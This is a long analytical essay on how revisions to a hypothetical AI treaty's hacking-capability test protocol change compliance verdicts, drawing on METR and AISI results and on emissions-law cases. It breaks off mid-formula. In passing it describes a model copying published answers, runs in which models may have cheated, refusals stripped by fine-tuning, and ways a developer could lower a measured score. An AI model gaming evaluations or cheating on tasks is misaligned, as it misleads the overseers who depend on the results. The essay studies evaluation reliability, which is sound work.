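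Context handling limits how much of a large token budget a model can use. A model can take in only so much text at once, and on a long task the record of its work can exceed that limit. In all their long runs, AISI and McFadyen's team used compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of the record with a summary, so their results don't show how much of the gain depends on it. But without some such method, a model might have to stop or lose its earlier steps before the budget ran out. An annex that allows 50 million tokens but doesn't mention compaction leaves each laboratory to decide how many of them the model can use.

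Web search, one of the tools that the panel added, can produce false gains. While repairing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions from the internet on 351 of the tasks it passed. With the site hosting them blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites with solutions to their hacking exercises, and browsing then helped very little. By their count, it found useful information in about 4% of cases. If the same applied to the company's model, most of its genuine gain from 150 to 210 minutes would have come from the budget. A jump after adding web search would then be a reason to look for leaked answers.

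The tasks and the checker can also change results. Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 480 of 731 tasks. One repair to the checker turned failures into passes without any change to the answers.

### Further training and human help

Further training can raise a result far more in one field than in another. In the same OpenAI study, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. On one set of questions about making biological weapons, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the human experts' level of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from better use of a web browser. In hacking, the model had never refused, and the extra training raised its results so little that the gain could have been chance.

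A protocol that forbids further training can pass a model that is able to answer dangerous questions but refuses to. This matters most when a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then remove the refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that testing such a release should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". If the weights stay on the company's servers, a test with heavy retraining simulates an attacker who has stolen them.

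Of all the parts of a protocol, human help has the least evidence about how it affects the result. In Wallace and colleagues' simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it got hints. That could mean that hints help a lot or that the models were weak. Models have improved since then, and in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten runs. An annex could let an expert step in whenever a model gets stuck, which would be realistic for a criminal group with one skilled hacker. But the result would then depend on the expert's skill, so two laboratories testing the same model could reach different verdicts.

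### Revealing an ability or adding one

A government defending the tougher test will say that it reveals what the model could already do, while the company will say that the testers added to what the model could do. If the treaty names an ability, which of them is right helps determine whether the panel corrected a mistake or changed the red line.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on what a model can reach, meaning what it can produce in practice within a limited budget. Training that makes reachable behaviour more common elicits an ability, and training that brings new behaviour within reach creates one. A common form of training changes the probability of each response y like this:

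q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Here p(y) is the probability of a response before training, q(y) the probability after it, R(y) the reward for that response, and β a measure of how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose a model produces a working exploit once in 1,000 tries. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and β at 0.1, the training multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000, and the model then succeeds 96% of the time. A tester could have found the exploit before training by asking a few thousand times, even though the model seems to have learned to hack during it. If the initial chance had been one in a trillion, the same training would have raised it to only about one in 45 million.

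Li and Liu's definition is difficult to use in a treaty because, as they point out, reach depends on the budget. An exploit that comes up once in 1,000 tries is out of reach for a tester with five attempts but well within reach for one with 5,000. The definition is useful once a budget exists, but a panel can't use it to choose the budget.

The possible changes to Annex A can be sorted by whether they reveal the model's ability or add to it. A better prompt reveals ability as long as it gives only general instructions, since a prompt that names the target's weak point has done part of the hacking. A larger budget also mostly reveals ability, because the model stays the same and learns only from its own actions, though the test then measures what it can do at $50 per attempt rather than at $5. The effect of tools depends on the tool. A file for notes stores the model's own work, web search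 brings in other people's knowledge, and a ready-made attack program might do most of the job itself. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) suggests deciding first whether the test is meant to judge the model or a product that people will use as it stands. Evaluators judging the model should try several scaffolds and not credit it with an advantage that only one of them gives, while those judging a product can treat the scaffold as part of what they are measuring. Training on new data can either reveal ability or add to it, since ending refusals reveals what the model can already do and a course in writing exploits may teach it something new.

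Cost would be a simpler dividing line for a treaty but an unreliable one, because a hacking tool that an attacker downloads for free still adds something the model lacked. Budgets do differ greatly in scale. AISI's long runs cost about $10 each, while Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with a computing budget in the millions. But developing a method can also cost much more than using it. Starace notes that METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models. Once somebody publishes a scaffold like that, everyone else gets it for free.

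The amount of information that training supplies is a better test for disputes about training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training. It proposes measuring how much a model absorbs from its training examples. The measure takes how badly the model predicted each example's answer before learning from it, subtracts how badly the finished model predicts new answers, and adds up the differences. The sum is close to zero if the examples contain only random answers, because memorising those doesn't help with new cases. In experiments, *Bits That Count* found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a comparable new one, and that a single example is sometimes enough to bring it out. *Quantifying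 Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 of a model's internal numbers can achieve up to half the improvement from full training.

A technical body could turn this into a procedure. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains only a small random fraction of a model's weights and divides the resulting score by the score after full training. It then does the same with similar models that researchers believe lack the ability. If the suspect model gets much closer to its full-training score than the others do, it probably had the ability already. The company would have to cooperate by giving access to the weights, and the comparison models must really lack the ability. The method also deals only with training, so it can't help decide whether ten million tokens is a fair budget.

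The most useful standard for budgets and tools is what a realistic misuser could do. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI companies already requires elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers and the expected use of the model. Wallace and colleagues described their misuser as a technically expert group with good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. The last condition matters because a group that could build its own model wouldn't need this one.

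This line replaces the question of whether a method reveals an ability or adds one with a question that evaluators can investigate. If the misuser in the treaty could buy ten million tokens and install a web browser, the test should include both, regardless of where the ability comes from. If that person couldn't retrain the model, a result that depends on retraining belongs in a research paper and shouldn't decide a verdict. States will still disagree about which misuser to assume, because a teenager, a criminal gang and an intelligence service have very different budgets, and no experiment can show which of them a treaty should guard against.

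### Where to stop on a rising curve

Even if everyone agrees that more tokens reveal a model's capability rather than add to it, the panel still has to choose a token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the budget doubles. If the trend held, the model would reach 50% at around 650 million tokens. That would cost about $130 per attempt at the average price AISI paid, so an attacker with only $10 to spend per attempt couldn't get the model to succeed half the time.

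If a model's score is still rising when the test reaches its token limit, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and it doesn't show how much a larger budget would add. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on AISI's hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. By the study's standard, a curve is nearly flat when ten times the tokens would add less than one percentage point.

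For a flat curve the choice of budget hardly matters, so science can more or less make it. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", large enough that more computing no longer brings new tasks within a model's range. There is some evidence that such points exist. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that scores level off eventually for models from every period he examined. But his data come largely from question-and-answer benchmarks, and on several of them newer models kept improving up to larger budgets than older ones. A budget that was informative when states signed the treaty may be too small three years later. (His data also bear on treaties that limit training compute. On one science benchmark, a model with a tenth of the training matched its larger rival by using about 14 times as many tokens.)

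Irregular has proposed another stopping point, the token budget at which cost per success is lowest. Cost per success is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at very small budgets, where almost no attempts succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly into hopeless runs. Stopping at the minimum would suit a treaty aimed at criminals who want to make money, but a government that badly wants to get into one particular network will pay well above it.

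A panel choosing 10 million tokens over 50 million is therefore partly deciding which attackers the treaty covers. Evaluators can draw the curve and price each point, but how well-funded an attacker the world should guard against is a policy decision. That decision has to be revisited as prices fall. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks falls by a factor of about 73 a year. The estimates vary widely, and they track whichever model is cheapest at the time, so the price of running one unchanged model will fall more slowly. If that price did fall by a factor of 73 a year, the 100 million tokens that cost $500 in the sample treaty would cost less than $100 within five months.

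The parties can at least make the choice of budget visible. An annex could set one budget for verdicts, state which attacker it represents, and require laboratories to also publish results at several larger budgets. When the next panel proposes a larger budget, delegates could then check before voting which models would newly cross the red line.

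## Measuring how many verdicts a revision changes

A *bridging study* runs the old protocol and the new one on the same models and compares the results. Delegates who have one before a vote know which models would get a different verdict and which part of the revision is responsible. Without one, they know that the panel considers the new test better, and the panel may well be right, but they don't know whose models the revision would make illegal.

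### Running two tests on the same models

The panel begins by choosing models, mostly ones whose old results are near the threshold, on both sides of it. Under a 180-minute limit, a model at 20 minutes will stay legal after almost any change to the tools, and a model at 30 hours will stay banned, so a study of only such models would show no changed verdicts. A few of them are still worth including because they show whether the revision moves all results by the same proportion. To avoid suspicion that it chose models to get a particular answer, the panel could commit in advance to testing every model whose old result is within a factor of two of the threshold, here between 90 and 360 minutes.

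The treaty bans models above the line. If companies have to delete them, the panel can test only models below the line and will never discover that a revision would have made a banned model legal. The treaty therefore needs to exempt sealed copies that only the testers may run.

The panel then runs both protocols afresh, though comparing new results with two-year-old records would take less work. The company may have updated the model since then, and the update could cause a difference in the results.

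Revisions usually combine several changes, and the study has to separate their effects. The panel in the sample treaty changed the tools and the token budget, so there are four combinations to run: neither change, new tools only, new budget only, and both. Each further change doubles the number. A panel that revises five things would need to run 32 combinations, and will probably run only seven: the old protocol, the new one, and each change by itself.

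Each combination also needs repeated attempts, because a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, makes six independent attempts at each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That comes to about 1,000 runs per model. The work takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to review the runs in which the model may have cheated. A bridging study with ten models and four combinations would need forty such evaluations. (The reviewers shouldn't know which protocol a run came from, in case they are stricter with one of them.)

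Extra attempts at the same tasks reduce only the smaller part of the uncertainty in a test result. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition averages out luck on the mixed tasks, but the larger uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the test, and only adding more tasks can reduce it.

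The last step is to count the verdicts that changed. A verdict changes when a model's old and new results fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The panel should report newly banned and newly legal models separately, because the net change would be zero if a revision banned three models and legalized three others. It should also publish each model's old and new results so that delegates who prefer a different threshold can redo the count.

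### What METR's January 2026 revision would have changed

METR revised its test in January 2026 and published results from both versions. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes two changes to the original version of March 2025. METR expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed the definition or human completion time of 53, and left 102 unchanged. It also replaced Vivaria, its in-house testing software, with Inspect, an open-source alternative from AISI.

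METR's tasks are mainly software engineering and machine learning, with some hacking, and METR doesn't ban anything. But its figures can show what such a revision would do to a treaty. Seven models have both an old and a new result in the comparison:

| Model | Old result (minutes) | New result (minutes) | Change | Limit of 100 minutes | Limit of 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | In breach both times | In breach both times |
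| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | In breach both times | Newly in breach |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | Newly in breach | Compliant both times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | Newly in breach | Compliant both times |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% | Compliant both times | Compliant both times |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | Compliant both times | Compliant both times |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | Compliant both times | Compliant both times |

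The revision changes two of the seven verdicts if the limit is 100 minutes, one if it is 180, and none if it is 240. So whether the same revision looks like routine maintenance or a new ban depends on the limit in the treaty, and nobody can tell which it is from a description of the method alone.

The two versions of GPT-4 fell sharply, so the revision didn't simply make the test tougher on developers. A five-minute limit would have banned both under the old version of the test but allowed both under the new one. The geometric mean change across all seven models was a fall of about 4%, even though the five newer models rose by about 23%. Because the results moved in both directions, no single percentage adjustment would suit every limit. To restore the old verdicts, a limit of 180 minutes would have to rise to somewhere between 214 and 320, while a limit of five minutes would have to fall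 below 3.5. Anyone who plans to move a limit to compensate therefore has to look at the models near it rather than at the average change.

The count also depends on which models are missing. METR had old estimates for 33 models and produced new ones for 14. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to their scaffold, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. The January comparison had no new figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model closest to the 180-minute line. Its old result was 173 minutes, so a rise of just over 4% would have taken it past the line. METR added it to the new series in February, but a delegate voting on the January figures would not have seen its new result.

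Companies often withdraw old models, and then nobody can retest them. METR ran o1-preview and a version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before the models became unavailable, but only with the old software. A treaty could prevent such gaps by requiring companies to deposit a working copy of every model they submit for testing. The technical body would also have to keep the old protocol working, including its software and any web pages the tasks rely on.

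Counting verdicts on existing models doesn't measure how a revision affects future ones. Under a 24-hour limit, the revision changes no verdicts in the table. But time horizons since 2023 doubled every 165 days on METR's old test and every 131 days on the new one. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's result on each test, the old trend reaches 24 hours after about 380 days and the new one after about 280, so companies planning their next models would have had over three months less before reaching the limit.

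### Separating the tasks from the software

METR's revision changed the tasks and the software together, so the table can't show which change moved the results. METR also ran five models with both kinds of software on the old tasks, and three models with both kinds on the new tasks. For o3, this fills in all four combinations of the kind the sample treaty's panel would need:

| o3's time horizon | Old software | New software |
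|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

(METR's main comparison gives 121 minutes for the last of these.) With either software, o3 crosses a 100-minute limit only on the new tasks, so the new tasks are responsible for that verdict. How much they added is less clear, because they raised the result by 23% with the old software and by 53% with the new. The software's effect also depends on the tasks. Switching to the new software cut the result by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Some of this variation may be due to chance in individual runs. But a panel that had tested the software only on the old tasks would have expected o3's result to fall.

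On the old tasks, the software change had these effects on the other four models:

| Model | Old software (minutes) | New software (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

METR compared each model's success rates task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, probably because its scaffold and prompts suited them. It concluded that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the overall change. That is a fair summary of the trend, but the new software alone gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 34% gain, which would have taken it past a limit of 150 minutes. The comparison didn't include GPT-5, so it doesn't show how much the software contributed to the one change of verdict at 180 minutes.

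### Changing the result without running the test again

METR's results from early 2026 show that revising the statistics row of an annex can also change a verdict, even though the model's attempts stay the same.

METR calculates time horizons with the curve from the sample protocol, p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. For each model, a computer finds the h and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. (A task with many near-duplicates counts for less.) Turning the formula round gives the task length at which the model succeeds at any chosen rate p:

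t_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals one quarter, so with b = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the curve is flatter (smaller b), the two horizons are further apart.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. This inflated the 50% horizon for the strongest models. The test contained few tasks that they usually failed, so little data fixed the point where their curves dropped to 50%, and a flatter curve reached that point at a longer task length. According to a note METR published that month, removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. The same correction would therefore have loosened a treaty limit set on the 50% horizon and tightened one set on the 80% horizon.

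The January comparison was made before this correction. A 1% reduction would bring Claude Opus 4's 101 minutes back under a limit of 100, and a 16% reduction would bring GPT-5's 214 minutes back under 180. At least one of the changed verdicts in the table may therefore have come from an arithmetic mistake.

The note then tried out other defensible ways of analysing the results, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example:

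| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's method after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | About 9 hours |
| One steepness shared by all models | A little over 8 hours |
| Adjustment for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

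Under a limit of ten hours, only METR's own method puts this model in breach.

The second row is an experiment by METR to show how the curve behaves. A model that did better on easy tasks would get a *lower* 50% horizon, because its curve would be steeper. A developer close to the limit could therefore lower its model's result by making the model more reliable on trivial tasks. The shared steepness in the next row would remove much of this effect, and METR found that it predicted results on unseen tasks better than any alternative. A panel would have good scientific grounds for adopting it, but doing so would also cut this model's result by about 30%.

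About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and a careful evaluator could reasonably exclude them because a model might have seen them in training. Excluding them changes the result by 5% to 10% for most models, but lowers it by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Its developer, Anthropic, told METR that it had not trained the model on any of those tasks. METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

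The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that its experts' guesses are somewhat less accurate. Experts supplied the times for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in the January version. METR thinks correcting these errors could lower the strongest models' horizons by anywhere from 0% to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), takes into account people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out when it averages times. This makes the tasks count as longer and raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Without any new runs, a rise of that size would put the company's model in the sample treaty over the limit, by raising its horizon from 150 minutes to between 192 and 221.

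### Overlapping ranges and equivalence

METR reported in January that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well. GPT-5's interval changed from 68–281 minutes to 117–480 minutes. The two intervals overlap heavily, and the new estimate of 214 minutes lies well inside the old one. A defender of the revision might conclude that the two tests are equivalent.

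That conclusion would be wrong, because the intervals describe how far the result might move if METR had drawn a different set of tasks. As METR points out, the two versions share many tasks, so much of that uncertainty affects both results alike and drops out when one compares them. A less precise test also has wider intervals, which are more likely to overlap. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, around an estimate of about 12. A revision could have multiplied that estimate by five without moving it outside the interval.

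Intervals do matter when the annex makes the verdict depend on them. The sample protocol uses the central estimate, but a treaty could require the whole interval to be above the limit before it finds a breach, which favours the developer. Or it could find a breach if any part of the interval is above the limit, which favours caution. Applied to the same seven models with a limit of 180 minutes, the three rules give different counts:

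| Rule for finding a breach | In breach under the old test | In breach under the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate above 180 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 |
| Whole interval above 180 | None | None |
| Any part of the interval above 180 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, o3 |

The revision changes the verdict on GPT-5 under the first rule and the verdict on o3 under the last. No model is in breach under the middle rule, not even one with a central estimate of 320 minutes.

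To show that two protocols are equivalent, a panel has to reverse the usual burden of proof. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference unless the data provide evidence of one, so a small, noisy study will usually find no difference whether or not one exists. An equivalence test assumes the difference is too big to accept unless the data rule that out. Drug regulators use this approach for generic medicines, which typically must deliver 80% to 125% as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original.

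A treaty panel could adopt the same margin and proceed as follows. For each model it divides the new result by the old one. It averages these ratios on a logarithmic scale, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the average. It declares the protocols equivalent only if the whole interval lies between 0.8 and 1.25. (The figure is 90% because the procedure combines two tests at the 5% level, one for too large a rise and one for too large a fall.)

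For example, when METR switched software, the average change across the five models it ran on the old tasks was a fall of about 6%, which would not be statistically significant in an ordinary test. The 90% interval runs from a fall of 28% to a rise of 21%, and its lower end is outside the margin, so the data don't establish equivalence. With results this scattered, even a revision with no average effect would need to be tested on about 14 models to have an 80% chance of passing. For the whole January revision, the interval for the five newer models runs from a rise of 7% to a rise of 41%, which fails the equivalence test and also points to a real increase. Both calculations treat the models as a random sample of those the treaty covers, which is doubtful because METR mostly retested leading models.

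The panel has to fix the margin before anyone sees the results, because someone who has already seen an interval of −28% to +21% can propose a margin of 30%. Choosing the margin also means deciding which verdicts may change. If the panel accepts changes by a factor of 0.8 to 1.25, a uniform change within the margin could still move any model with an old result between 144 and 225 minutes across a 180-minute limit. Individual models can also move further than the average, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Delegates therefore need the count of changed verdicts even when the revision passes.

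The same percentage change in time horizon can represent different changes in ability at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and estimated how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty barely rose from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The falls of 35% and 57% for the old GPT-4 models were largely within this 2-to-30-minute range, and may reflect only a small difference in how many tasks they solved. Whether a revision passes should therefore depend on the results for models near the threshold, with results for distant models given only as context.

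### When the new test measures something else

METR acknowledged that its revision sharpened the estimates but also made a "slight change in the quantity being estimated", which it considered worth accepting for a better test. It thought the new tasks probably came from "a slightly different distribution of difficulty", and attributed this to updating its task pool without rigid criteria for inclusion.

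Nguyen and Fithian's definition explains why this can happen. They define a time horizon relative to a particular distribution of tasks, meaning a particular mix of subjects, formats and levels of difficulty. If the mix changes, the horizon can change too, even with perfect measurement and unlimited attempts, because one of two tasks that each take a person three hours may be far easier for a model. The old and new results for GPT-5 could then both be right, each for its own mix.

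A research organisation can reasonably accept a slight change in the quantity being measured in exchange for a better test. A treaty panel has less freedom because the sample clause sets its 180-minute limit for "the listed tasks", so changing the list changes what the limit means. The panel can reduce the problem by recording the intended mix of tasks when states adopt the treaty, such as the share in each kind of hacking and each range of lengths, and choosing replacements to match. It should also keep a core of unchanged tasks in every version. If models' results hold steady on the core but rise on the full set, the new tasks are the likely cause, and the panel can check whether they fit the agreed mix.

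METR has since made a larger revision. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The updated test adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged whether the designs were useful. Faisal noted in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

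A treaty panel that made changes like these would have to account for differences in scoring as well as the longer list of tasks. When people do the scoring, the result depends on who the judges are and how strict they are that day, so the same judges would need to score work from both versions without knowing which version each piece came from.

METR had little choice about adding harder tasks. Since May, its results page had carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing set, and by November the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But once a test has run out of hard tasks, it is very difficult to compare with its replacement, because the strongest models have no reliable score on the old version. The panel would have to measure the effect of the change on weaker models and assume it was the same for the strongest,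 but in January the results for older and newer models moved in opposite directions. A technical body should therefore add harder tasks early, while the leading models still fail enough of the old ones for both versions to give a usable number.

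## Arguments that a revision is procedural, and arguments that it is substantive

Delegates who agree on everything a bridging study measured can still disagree about its legal meaning. One might call the rise in the company's result from 150 minutes to 210 an improvement in measurement, while another might call it a new ban. No court has decided this question for an AI model, but regulators and industries have argued over it for fifty years in air pollution law, where an emissions limit usually comes with a prescribed method for testing the chimney or exhaust pipe.

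### The case for calling a revision procedural

A government defending the new annex will first point out that the limit in the treaty text is 180 minutes both before and after the revision. It will add that states already had to forbid models above that limit, and that the revision only specifies which models those are.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made this argument in the 1990s. Many American pollution limits came with a "reference test", a set procedure for measuring emissions. In 1984 a court ruled that only the reference test for smoke could prove a breach of the smoke limit. EPA's *Credible Evidence Revisions* (1997) let officials also use other evidence, such as readings from continuous monitors. Companies complained that this would make every limit stricter. EPA replied that the change "merely addresses an evidentiary issue", and compared it to radar guns, which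 help police catch more speeding drivers without changing the speed limit.

EPA also responded to companies that had grown used to weak testing. It pointed out that officials inspected large plants about once a year and typically saw a reference test once every five years. The owners usually scheduled and ran these tests themselves, so they could tune their equipment beforehand. It is hard to see why an owner should have a right to keep that arrangement, since protecting reliance on weak tests would make the worst tests the hardest to replace. The same goes for a state whose companies have learned how to stay under 180 minutes on a test that stops at one million tokens.

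The opposite view, that more testing makes a limit stricter, also has awkward consequences. EPA argued that an official who suspects a plant could not then order an extra test without changing the law. Under the same view, a treaty panel would need every parliament's consent before it could rerun a test that gave a suspicious result.

The radar gun comparison is less helpful than it looks, though. A radar gun measures miles per hour, the same unit the speed limit is set in. EPA could make the comparison because it kept the reference tests as the benchmark and counted other evidence only if it was relevant to what those tests would have shown. In the reference test for smoke, a trained observer judges how dark the plume is, with the sun at a certain angle. A continuous monitor instead shines its own light through the smoke. EPA already used such monitors to certify the observers, so it had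 good grounds for saying that both measured the same thing.

The revised Annex A has no such link to the old one, because giving a model ten million tokens is not a way to estimate what it would have done with one million. EPA's argument therefore works for a second laboratory that repeats the existing protocol, or for a cheap test that predicts the Annex A result. It covers the tenfold increase in the token budget only if the treaty's red line is an ability that exists independently of both tests, which depends on how the clause is worded.

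### The case for calling it substantive

Opponents of the revision argue that it changes what the company has to do. The company could sell its model under the first version of Annex A but can't under the revised version. Its engineers must now withdraw the model or weaken it, so the duty has changed for them even though the number in the treaty is the same.

American trade associations took this position when they challenged EPA's rule in court. According to Judge Randolph's summary in *Clean Air Implementation Project v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998), they argued that the test method is an integral part of the standard. A more sensitive test might find emissions above the limit when the original test would have found them below it, and testing more often could have a similar effect. Some companies told EPA that the limits assumed a plant would meet them only 95% of the time. A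 yearly test would find such a plant over the limit about once in twenty years, while a monitor recording hourly averages would find it over the limit for about 438 hours every year, with no change in how the plant ran. EPA denied that the limits had ever allowed plants to exceed them 5% of the time. If EPA was right, the monitor only exposed breaches. But if a limit did allow occasional excesses, moving from a yearly test to a continuous one would be a large change in the rule.

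Opponents also argue that states accepted a burden whose size they knew. Negotiators presumably chose 180 minutes after looking at a list of models and their results, and those results came from the first version of the test. The closest American case concerns dust from cement kilns. In 1971 EPA limited new kilns to 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of raw material, and by law it had to show that plants could meet that limit. It relied heavily on a test result of 0.20 pounds from one plant in Pennsylvania. An engineer for the industry recalculated that result as about 0.40 pounds, which would have exceeded the limit.

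The manufacturers also pointed out that EPA's contractor had not tested the plant the way inspectors would test new ones. No sampling episode had lasted longer than 30 minutes, while the regulation required two-hour averages. A handwritten note suggested that the plant had been holding back production, while compliance tests had to be run at or above the maximum production rate. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Leventhal wrote that a significant difference between the techniques used to set a standard and those used to enforce it "raises serious questions about the validity of the standard". The court sent the matter back to EPA for an explanation without striking the limit down.

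The same case contains an even closer parallel to Annex A. EPA reported that a second kiln, in Oregon, had exceeded the proposed limit but measured below 0.30 pounds under a revised test method. The judges thought this was because the final regulation had dropped one of the draft's sampling techniques. So a plant could go from failing to passing because the method changed, while the limit stayed at 0.30.

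EPA later read *Portland Cement* narrowly, as a ruling on the evidence an agency needs when it first sets a standard. That reading fairly describes what the court ordered, but the mismatch that worried the judges can arise just as easily later, when the test changes but the limit doesn't. If 180 minutes was a sensible limit because acceptable models scored below it with one million tokens, someone needs to explain why it is still sensible with ten million.

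The federal appeals court in Washington applied the point to a later change of method in Randolph's opinion in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). A 1992 rule required states to add regular monitoring to a plant's permit if the emission standard for that plant had none. In 1998 two EPA officials signed a guidance document, which the agency put on its website. Under the guidance, states also had to review the monitoring in existing standards, except for some categories that EPA presumed to be adequate, and to demand more where they found it lacking. The court held that EPA had "in effect amended" the 1992 rule without the public procedure for amendments, so the broader reading could not stand.

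On the way to that result, Randolph wrote that test methods and the frequency of testing are "surely 'substantive' requirements", and that a new way of measuring compliance can affect how strict a limit is. He gave the example of a company that has to test its chimney every month instead of every year. According to the companies, a single test could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a day or more, so the change would be a burden even for a plant that passed every time. (This kind of burden matters less for AI. With 100 tasks, five attempts at each and $5 per million tokens, the first version of Annex A costs at most $2,500 per model to run and the revised version $25,000. A company that builds frontier models won't notice the difference, but it will notice the ban.)

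*Appalachian Power* supports the opponents well, but it doesn't establish that every new test method is substantive. The court struck down the guidance because it went beyond the text of the 1992 rule, and neither side had named a particular emission standard that it would change. Two years earlier, in the trade associations' case, the same judge had declined to rule on whether new evidence made the limits stricter. There were about 130 reference tests, and as far as the court knew, the new evidence might affect some standards but not others. If EPA ever used such evidence against a company in court, the company could raise the objection as a defence, and the judges could then examine a concrete effect.

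That caution is sensible, because the substantive argument can easily be applied to almost any revision, since almost any change to a protocol alters somebody's result. METR's change of software alone raised one model's time horizon by 34%. If every such change needed ratification, states would be stuck with the existing annex even if its checker marked correct answers wrong. The argument about a known burden is also incomplete, because states that ratified the sample treaty knew that a panel would update Annex A, and so accepted the risk of a harder test as part of that burden. They therefore have to argue that this update went further than anyone could reasonably have expected, which requires evidence of what the negotiators did expect.

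### The European emissions case

Both arguments were made in a European dispute over a car emissions limit. A 2007 EU regulation limits how much a new diesel car may emit of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. Under the current standard, Euro 6, the limit is 80 milligrams per kilometre. The EU's legislature, the Parliament and the Council, set that limit itself and left the tests to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission could amend only "non-essential elements" of the regulation, but it had to adapt the tests if they stopped reflecting emissions on real roads. This is close to the arrangement in the sample treaty, with the Commission in the place of the expert panel.

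For years, car emissions were tested only in a laboratory. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of breaking American emission rules, and the company admitted that it had fitted cars with software that detected a laboratory test, ran the emission controls properly during it and switched them off afterwards. Tests after the scandal showed that, on the road, almost all recent diesel cars in Europe, from many manufacturers, emitted far more than the limit.

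The Commission responded in March 2016 by adding a road test, using portable equipment mounted on the car. In April it set the values that a car must not exceed in that test:

road-test value = conformity factor × 80 mg/km

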